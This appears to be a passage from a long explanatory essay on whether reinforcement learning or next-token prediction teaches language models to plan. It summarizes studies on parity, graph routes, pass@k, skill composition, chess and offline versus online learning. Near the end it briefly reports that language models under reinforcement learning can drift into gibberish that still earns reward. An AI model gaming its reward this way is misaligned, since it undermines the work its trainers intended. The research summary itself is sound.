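$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds.

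Reinforcement learning always trains the model in a closed loop, because the tokens it generates become part of its later input. The loop includes an outside environment only when the model uses tools or acts in that environment. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches databases and updates calendars, where the result of one call determines what the agent should do next.

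### Why reward makes answers longer

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, explain one way that reinforcement learning can succeed where next-token prediction stalls. Their main task is to find the parity of $d$ bits, where each bit is 1 or −1 and the parity is their product. For the bits 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short answer gives only the parity, −1. A long answer gives the running products 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, the last of which is the parity.

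Long answers are easy to learn because each number depends only on the previous number and one new bit, but short answers are very hard because flipping any bit changes the result. A model that uses all but one of the bits therefore does no better than guessing on short answers.

The training data contain long answers with probability $p$ and short ones otherwise. A model trained by next-token prediction soon writes correct long answers, and it writes them about as often as they occur in the data. The rest of the time it gives a short answer that is only a guess. Its accuracy when it samples from its predictions is therefore

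$$p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5 percent if a quarter of the data are long.

If the model always picks the most likely token, however, its accuracy stays at 50 percent whenever $p$ is below one-third. The first bit is the most likely first token because every long answer and half of the guesses begin with it. After writing it, the model assigns probability $2p/(1+p)$ to continuing and $(1-p)/(1+p)$ to stopping. With $p=0.25$ these are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model stops after copying the first bit. When $p$ is above one-third, continuing is more likely than stopping, and every answer is right.

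With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, transformers still did no better than chance on parity after about ten million training sequences. Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so their size was not the problem. With 11 or 12 bits, transformers eventually learned the task from next-token prediction alone.

The simplest of the reinforcement learning algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues tested is STaR. The model answers many problems, and training then applies ordinary next-token prediction to its correct answers. All of the long answers pass this filter but only half of the short ones, so the share of long answers becomes

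$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\frac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, just as retraining on successful games doubled the odds of a first diamond in the three-cards game. One round raises $p$ from 25 to 40 percent, which is past the threshold. If $p$ starts at 1 percent, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified model made of linear predictors, provided long answers are not exponentially rare in the number of bits. In transformers trained on 50 bits, accuracy rose quickly from chance to 100 percent while answers lengthened from 1 number to 50. GRPO had the same effect, although starting it too early in pretraining sometimes produced longer answers that were still wrong.

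The parity experiment measures an increase in written reasoning. It involves no planning, because no number in a long answer depends on a later one. The training data contained long answers from the start, and the model learned the task quickly from prediction alone when they made up three-quarters of the data. Reward in effect corrected the data mixture by making long answers more common. Preventing the model from stopping after the first number should have worked too.

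Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when small transformers learned to multiply five-digit numbers. When 10 or 25 percent of the data showed the full calculation, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from almost zero to 100 percent, measured with the model always choosing the most likely token. In some runs, however, sampling from the pretrained model already produced correct full calculations about as often as they occurred in the data, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that reward created the ability. With seven-digit numbers and full calculations in 10 percent of the data, the model never learned the method during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had no existing ability to strengthen.

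Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5 percent of which came with worked solutions. With reinforcement learning, the model soon matched one fine-tuned entirely on worked solutions. It then improved further and wrote solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. They suspect that these later gains came from material the model had seen in pretraining.

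### Finding routes on a remembered map

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a graph. Unlike in the path-star task, the graph never changes and does not appear in the prompt, so the model must learn its connections from examples. Each example gives a start, a goal and then a valid path between them. The model trains on about a fifth of the possible start-goal pairs, with ten random paths for each, and is tested on the rest.

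Suppose the graph is a map of a city. Of the recorded trips to the harbor that pass through the market, three-quarters go next to the bridge and a quarter to the park. Wang and colleagues prove that ideal supervised training reproduces these proportions:

$$P(k\mid t,m)=\frac{N_{t,m,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{t,m,k'}}$$

where $N_{t,m,k}$ counts how often a trip to goal $t$ went from place $m$ to place $k$. The result assumes that the prediction depends only on the goal and the current place, which was roughly true of the one-layer transformers they trained.

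If no recorded trip to the museum passes through the market, the formula doesn't determine what the model should do at the market when it is heading to the museum. Other trips may show that the market leads to the bridge and that the bridge leads to the museum, but supervised training doesn't reward the model for combining these facts.

Policy gradient training has the model generate its own paths and gives a reward of 1 for each valid one. With no reward for invalid paths, this amounts to supervised training on the valid paths the model just generated. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the method's advantage to exploration, since the model sometimes finds valid paths that were not in the original data. Accuracy on unseen pairs improved with policy gradient training and fell with further supervised training on the original data.

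But the model gradually stopped using alternative routes. Once every path it produces is valid, every path earns the same reward, so on average training favors none of them. Each update still makes the path the model took more likely, though, and nothing corrects the imbalances that build up by chance. In the experiments, the model ended up with one path for each pair, and its accuracy on unseen pairs began to fall. A penalty for departing from the original model preserved more variety but lowered accuracy on the training pairs.

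Q-learning, a form of dynamic programming, instead estimates the value of each possible next step. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for moving between places that are not connected. The value of going from $m$ to $k$ on the way to a different place $t$ then approaches

$$Q(t,m,k)=(A_{mk}-1)+R_{kt}$$

where $A_{mk}$ is 1 if $m$ connects to $k$, $R_{kt}$ is 1 if the goal can be reached from $k$, and both are otherwise 0. Every good next step has a value of 1, so training gives the model no reason to prefer one good route to another.

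Q-learning preserved variety and did better than policy gradient on unseen pairs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Q-learning reward also identifies invalid moves. With a reward only for complete valid paths, Q-learning failed almost completely. With the more detailed reward, it learned about as well from paths generated by the original model as from paths generated by the model being trained. In this case, varied attempts and informative rewards mattered more than whether the learner produced the attempts itself.

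The experiment measures whether a model can produce valid routes for new pairs, which is planning in the everyday sense. Success is weaker evidence that the network computes a plan internally, because a model that has stored which places lead to which goals can pick a good next step without working out the rest of the route.

### Selecting abilities or creating them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is $q$ per attempt, the chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

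$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models also tended to assign a high probability to the trained models' answers, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the models better at finding solutions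 they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

By contrast, fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, raised pass@k at every $k$. This training is open-loop, so learning to predict better text extended the model's abilities more than learning by acting did. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself undergone reinforcement learning, so closed-loop training still helped produce the data.

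One objection is that a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if another language model also judges its reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base version at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024.

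Rewarding only the final answer can also improve reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 percent. If a fifth of the responses reason correctly, the average reward is 0.42. Correct reasoning earns more than that on average and flawed reasoning less, so GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

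Lucky answers probably explain part of Yue and colleagues' result, but not all of it. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also caught up in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Another objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, a study from NVIDIA, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovered strategies that the base model did not find even with extensive sampling. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, also from NVIDIA, reports that the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to decline.

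### Building shortcuts from smaller steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this question on a task where they knew all the pretraining data and could check every step. The model shortens strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They pretrained a transformer on chains of random single steps, some of which lengthened the string. They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right letter. The model could use only 256 tokens, too few to write out every step for the harder strings.

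The pretrained model solved no problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, going straight from "bae" to "a".

Such a result doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed. If it solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 1,024 attempts would miss the solution about 90 percent of the time. But training did not depend on the model producing a complete solution to a hard problem by chance. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then found shortcuts and reused them. Training therefore seems to have built the ability from existing parts rather than selected a finished one.

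Those parts depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often shortening steps followed one another. Models pretrained on longer runs of these steps later learned more shortcuts. A control model pretrained on the same overall proportion of shortening steps, but with fewer in a row, learned far fewer shortcuts.

The experiment also measures how many invalid steps a model writes. In rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful attempts, the model kept using many invalid shortcuts. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Apart from a positive factor, GRPO changes the tendency to use it by

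$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. If each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, the attempts with the shortcut average −0.5, so reinforcement learning makes the shortcut less common. Rejection fine-tuning would copy it from the one success. Reinforcement learning here teaches the model to avoid errors, which is different from recovering after making one.

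Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterward, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four groups of 40 that required shortcuts. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, in seven of the nine circuits where that shortcut applied.

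Reward lengthened the written reasoning in the parity task but shortened it here, because space was limited. A model that skips from "bae" to "a" must either work out the missing step internally or remember the result. The circuits used new variable names each time, so memorized strings can't explain the model's success on them. This result comes closer to latent planning, but the researchers checked only what the model wrote, not its activations.

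Other studies disagree about when models learn to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning taught language models new skills by composing ones they already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended this ability to problems with three to five parts if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part problems. Without those examples there was no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. This may be because a model that never combines skills successfully gets no reward to learn from.

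In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, but the gains often failed to carry over to problems that combined those skills. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills they involve, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for the combined tasks.

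*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the number puzzle Countdown to distinguish generalizing to new combinations from generalizing to longer problems. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used expressions with new structures. They had persistent trouble when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression, as in 50 − (8 × (4 − 1)). This may be a lookahead problem, because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to 50 before writing the calculation that makes it the right choice.

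### Wider search in chess

Shen and colleagues studied models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters at every stage of training on chess. Pretraining used human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving puzzles. The continuations in the fine-tuning data came from a pretrained model, so the models had no examples of a chess engine's search to learn from.

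The puzzles involve only limited interaction with an outside environment. After each correct move, the opponent plays the reply stored in the solution. A wrong move ends the puzzle, so the model never has to play on from its own mistake, and the experiment does not measure recovery from errors on the board.

Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that the models solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts. Models that reached lower loss on human games in pretraining consistently did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

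To see whether training only sharpened existing preferences, Shen and colleagues tested the formula

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ gives the probability of move $a$ in position $s$ after supervised fine-tuning. An exponent of 2 would turn probabilities of 60 and 40 percent into about 69 and 31. Sharpening of this kind never changes the order of the moves. The formula fit the results only moderately well, and the best exponent varied from position to position.

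On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The same model can therefore provide evidence for either side of the dispute, depending on the puzzle's difficulty.

The written continuations give the most direct evidence about planning after pretraining, because they show which lines the model considered. After reinforcement learning, the models considered more alternatives, predicted the opponent's replies better and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Reinforcement learning improved the written search that supervised fine-tuning had introduced. The experiment does not show whether reward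 would have produced that search by itself, or whether the models also planned better in their activations.

### Rewarding the prediction of ordinary text

Reinforcement learning can also use recorded text as a source of reward. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing before predicting how a passage continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends at one of its token boundaries, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO compares them.

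This is only partly closed-loop training. The model's own reasoning becomes input for its prediction, but a wrong prediction doesn't change the passage the model sees at the next position. The reward, like the loss in teacher forcing, measures agreement with what someone wrote rather than the result of an action.

If one continuation has a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, ordinary next-token training teaches the model those probabilities. But a reward for exact matches is highest when the model always predicts the more likely continuation.

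Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to write out its reasoning, rather than the untrained network that the method's name suggests. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, leaving out tokens that a smaller model could easily predict. The table shows the percentage of tokens predicted correctly in held-out text.

| Model and method | Easier tokens | Medium | Hardest tokens |
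|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct prediction | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After reinforcement pre-training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

After the training, written reasoning improved the model's predictions, which it had previously made much worse. The final model was 3 to 4 points better than the original model predicting directly, but it used far more computation for each token. Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy on a set of reasoning problems rose from 51.2 to 56.3 percent, before any reinforcement learning on such problems. Further next-token training on the same mathematics text lowered it to 10.7 percent. That drop may be partly because the model lost its habit of reasoning before it answers, since the text contained solutions without the long reasoning the model had learned to write.

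These results measure how much written reasoning improves prediction, but they do not show whether the model learned to plan. In principle, the method could reward planning on a lookahead task such as path-star. On a graph with two arms, guessing the first node earns a reward half the time, while writing out the path backward from the goal always earns it. If the model sometimes traced the path this way by chance, reward would make it do so more often, just as it made long answers more common in the parity task. The model would then learn to look ahead even though its predictions never changed the text it was trying to predict.

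## Can variety of text replace variety of action?

A language model is trained on text about far more situations than it acts in. Pretraining covers text by engineers, novelists and chess players, while reinforcement learning usually covers a narrower range of tasks whose answers a program can check. This imbalance would matter little if a network could learn as much about planning from reading about many situations as from acting in them.

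Prediction diversity is variety in the sequences a model learns to predict. Control diversity is variety in the situations where a model must act and receives a score for the results. Chess shows that training can provide one without much of the other. A million recorded games between strong players, all from one opening, contain a huge number of different positions. But hardly any of the games show what happens after a player leaves the queen undefended by mistake, and a network that predicts these games never has to continue from its own moves. A single chess program that can answer any move supplies no recorded games to predict, but a network that plays against it can lose its queen in many different ways and receive a score each time.

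The variety of control experience the chess program provides depends on what the network tries. If both always play the same moves, they repeat one game. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts in a fixed environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with different rules. In chess, these would be more games, more starting positions, and variants in which the pieces move differently. According to the paper, language agents often fail when the rules change, so even a vast number of games under the same rules may lack the variety an agent needs.

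### The substitution argument

The claim that varied text can replace varied action rests on three premises:

1. Text records many agents solving many problems.
2. Predicting these agents well requires modeling how they plan.
3. A network that can model planning can use that model to plan.

If all of these conditions hold, enough variety in prediction could produce planning without any variety in control. Hubinger and colleagues' diversity formula is consistent with this, since it counts distinct cases whether the network predicts them or acts in them.

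### What recordings leave out

Text records what many agents did, but the records are incomplete. Like the recorded games of the slot machine expert, they often omit what the agent knew and what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. More data may not fix the first omission.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measures how much worse a program learns when it cannot choose its own actions. The program tries to identify the hidden rule of a simulated world by eliminating candidates. It took 11.2 steps on average when it chose its own actions and 14.7 when it watched a policy that acted at random. When watching, it also failed to identify two-fifths of the rules within the limit, because random actions rarely produced the conditions in which those rules made a difference.

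However, anyone who read the log of the chosen actions could have identified the rule just as fast. The random recordings failed only because they were uninformative. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about text in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Scientific articles and accounts of debugging describe what people changed and what happened next, and a model can get this information by reading. But people run experiments to settle their own doubts, and a model may be unsure about something else.

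### How many tasks it takes to stop memorizing

A network that can memorize problems can predict problem solvers without modeling how they solve them. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks it takes before a transformer stops relying on memorized tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The transformer sees up to 16 random inputs $x$ with their targets, $y=w^\top x$ plus noise, and predicts each target from its input and the earlier pairs. Training used a fixed set of $M$ tasks, with new inputs and noise every time, and the tests also used new tasks.

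A memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the $M$ it knows. It averages the stored lists, giving list $w^{(i)}$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\left(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the pairs so far. A predictor that uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, can handle any task:

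$$\hat w=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far, $y$ lists their targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is a single number $w$, the stored tasks are 1 and 3, and the new task is 5. With the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, one example with $x=1$ and $y=5$ makes the memorizing predictor almost certain that $w$ is 3, and further examples can't raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one example and 4.88 after ten identical ones.

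With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of each task made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

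Memorizing gives the lowest possible training loss here, so the transformer generalized only because it didn't reach that minimum. Adding layers or widening them raised the threshold of data variety needed for generalization, and a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it. A bigger network may therefore need more varied data to generalize rather than memorize.

The variety of a set of tasks depends on how widely they are spread as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on tasks drawn from a cap on the surface of a sphere and tested them on tasks from the opposite side. They generalized once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its center, regardless of the number of dimensions. By analogy, a million games from one opening could be many tasks with little spread. The shift from memorizing to generalizing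 seems robust, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it consistently across several kinds of prediction problem.

Variety also discourages memorizing when networks learn by acting. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of video games. The agents overfitted to small sets of levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

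Regression involves no lookahead, though, so these thresholds don't measure how much text it takes to learn planning. Variety also removes only shortcuts that depend on seeing the same cases again. The lookup that networks learn on path-star graphs works on every such graph, so even unlimited data would not remove it.

Variety among the people in the data may help too. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained transformers on a navigation task. Recordings of an expert interacting with a novice produced more robust models than recordings of the expert alone. Models that could represent the two as separate agents behaved like experts even when expert behavior was rare in the data. This supports the idea that a predictor benefits from modeling who is acting, but it doesn't show that the model reproduces the expert's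 planning.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an imitator can use a strategy in situations that its training recordings never contained. Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, and the hidden influences among them change in every episode. The player can set one variable at a time and see how the others respond. After five experiments, it has to make a named variable as large as possible. An expert program tries each variable in turn, works out the influences and then takes the best action. The researchers trained a transformer on the expert's episodes by behavior cloning.

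D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the tests the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design made it treat D like the others. It still earned close to the maximum reward. Its final actions matched the expert's better than those of four simpler rules, such as picking the variable whose experiment had changed the target most.

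In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which. The expert experimented only on those five. The network learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen together, experimenting once on each relevant variable.

These recordings lack the usual gaps because the expert starts out knowing no more about the influences than the learner does and tries every relevant variable. The data therefore include the consequences of each choice. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal systems are small and that the recordings include experiments. They also cite a study by Kosoy and others in which behavior cloning performed poorly on a causal learning task.

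Trying the variables in order could be a habit. The final action is closer to planning, because the network has to use what it has learned about each variable's effect on the target. But the tests covered only behavior, so they don't show how the network chose.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. In each episode of a text game, one feature (color, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four example episodes covering two of the features, and the test used the third. Chinchilla succeeded on the third feature only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It had evidently learned enough from text to extend the strategy to a new feature, but it needed a carefully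 chosen prompt to do so.

A predictor can also learn facts needed for planning without doing any planning itself. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) describes transformers trained on sequences of random actions from five standard planning problems, labeled by whether each action was possible. From some of these transformers, the researchers extracted descriptions in STRIPS, a notation that lists what each action requires and what it changes. The descriptions were accurate enough for ordinary planning software to solve problems with new starting points and goals. However, the training data were unusually informative because they included impossible actions, which people seldom write about.

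### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know if it succeeds at many goals. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

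They prove that anyone who knows such a policy can work out how the environment behaves. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the policy, then

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001.

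The proof relies on observing which of two goals an agent chooses to pursue. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. A robot can aim for the door to open either at most 60 times in 100 presses or more than 60 times. A competent robot will usually pursue the likelier goal, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability is below or above 0.6. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

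Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities of an action's outcomes if the next action has to achieve the goal. For example, an agent can press the better of two buttons without knowing how often either works.

Unlike a short-sighted agent, a next-token predictor outputs probabilities, though it seems just as short-sighted. If the recordings contain actions and their results, a model that predicts the results accurately already has a world model for those actions. Good predictions on the recordings guarantee nothing about actions nobody recorded. An agent that is competent at many long goals must have a world model that covers those actions too, since the goals can involve any action in any state.

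Richens and colleagues' theorem does not depend on how the agent learned. In their experiments, agents learned from recordings of random behavior in an environment with 20 states, and longer recordings made them competent at longer goals. A model that predicts what skilled people do when pursuing stated goals could therefore meet the theorem's conditions, if it remained competent when acting on its own predictions.

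The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

### The case for learning from experience

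In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people cannot take AI much beyond what people know. They write that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People abandoned such explanations by testing predictions against the world. Without a similar check, a model would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long periods from rewards measured in the environment, such as exam results or a material's strength, and to plan with a world model that the agents keep correcting.

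Their main example is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Because this also gave AlphaProof a thousand times as many proofs, the example does not separate the effect of acting from the effect of more data. The argument about spirits also concerns false beliefs, and a model could inherit every mistaken theory in its training text and still plan competently within those theories, as people did.

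Silver and Sutton's objection is stronger when the plan depends on an untested fact. A model that has only read that a bridge is open can plan a good route across it and still get stuck if the bridge is closed. Reading about other people's experiments helps only if someone has checked that bridge.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that most text gives the results of human reasoning without the steps, so a predictor can exploit patterns in the text without learning how to reason. They suspect that pretraining on such text leaves a model in a local minimum, where small changes cannot improve it, and that later reinforcement learning cannot easily get it out.

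One experiment tested this in Go on a 9-by-9 board. One network learned by reinforcement learning from the start. Others learned from the games of 100 top players, and some of these then trained further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from what they had learned.

| Opponent of the network trained only by reinforcement learning | Win rate of that network |
|---|---|
| Human games only | 100% |
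| Human games, then reinforcement learning with a weak penalty | 66% |
| Human games, then reinforcement learning with a strong penalty | 92% |

The penalty is designed to keep a network close to human play, so these results partly measure the penalty's effect. Han and colleagues concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both routes could reach the same policy. But they argue that language models need it because they otherwise drift into gibberish that earns reward.

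They also tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, and average accuracy was 12 percent in one and 29 percent in the other. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better, which they credit to reinforcement learning. But in one of the languages, o1 did no better than GPT-4o at printing short words, and both models scored zero on the two harder tasks.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning from scratch is also impractical in ordinary language. With 40,000 possible tokens, a network that writes at random has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of producing a particular ten-token answer. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few tokens. Pretraining on text solves the same problem by making a correct answer likely enough that the network sometimes earns a reward.

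Reward-based pretraining does not have to involve much acting, either. Like reinforcement pre-training, *RLP* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that improves its predictions of ordinary text, so it adds reward but very little variety of action.

### Three possible answers

Training on text might teach a model how to plan without leading it to use that ability. A pretrained model could then continue a story about a careful planner, yet not plan when solving a problem of its own. Text might instead teach the model to plan without special encouragement, but only a short way ahead. Or a network might need to act in order to learn to plan at all.

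| Possible answer | What a model trained only on text should do | What training by acting should add |
|---|---|---|
| The ability but not its use | Plan well, but only with the right prompt or intervention | Fast gains from a few environments, which carry over to many others |
| Both in weak form | Plan a few steps ahead without prompting | Gradual gains, like those from better or more varied text |
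| Acting is needed for the ability | Fail on unfamiliar problems that require planning, whatever the prompt | New mechanisms, which apply only as widely as the environments vary |

Chinchilla's dependence on its prompt fits the idea that a model can have an ability it doesn't use. The online essay *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives a related account, in which a predictor gradually comes to resemble a control system because post-training narrows the range of scenarios it readily simulates and surrounding software turns its outputs into actions.

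Base models that choose "an" because of the upcoming noun do so without special prompting, so they fit the idea of a weak ability better. These models and the networks that learned path-star graphs from recordings are evidence against the claim that acting is always necessary. Networks might still need to act to learn plans longer than a line of verse, or plans that have to change when something goes wrong.

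### Comparisons that vary the two kinds of diversity

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the two, using 31 robot-control and simple video-game tasks. Each agent learns a world model and then trains a policy on the outcomes the model predicts. An active agent collects its own data, and a passive agent learns from the active agent's complete recordings. A "tandem" agent starts with different parameters from the active agent but receives the same training batches in the same order, much like a second network trained on saved self-play games.

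The passive and tandem agents often did worse than the active one. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The typical place on its path appeared 650 times in the recordings, compared with 54.5 times for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Small differences in what these two agents learned led them to places the recordings barely covered, and they had no chance to correct the resulting errors. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had found the same effect in Atari games, where the active and passive networks preferred different actions in over 75 percent of states on average.

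Chen and colleagues then changed the passive agents' data.

| Passive agent's data | Kind of diversity changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the later, more expert half of the recordings | Less prediction diversity | Worse than with all the recordings |
| Recordings by an agent that sought out unfamiliar states | More prediction diversity | Usually better than the agent that made them, but poor on two hard tasks |
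| Full recordings, plus 10 percent from the agent's own actions | More control diversity | About as good as the active agent |

The expert half also contained less data, which may explain some of the loss. When the agent collected its own data only after its world model began making unusually large errors, an average of 5.7 percent was enough. Varied recordings can therefore replace much of an agent's own experience, but a small amount of that experience is more efficient because it covers the states its current policy reaches. The scores do not show whether any of these policies plan.

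Much of the debate about language models concerns a 2025 paper by Chu and others, whose conclusion became the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that in many such comparisons, the training runs also differ in data quality, optimization or the base model's ability. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the memorization largely to training prompts that never vary. With varied prompts and worked reasoning, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on that paper's decision-making tasks.

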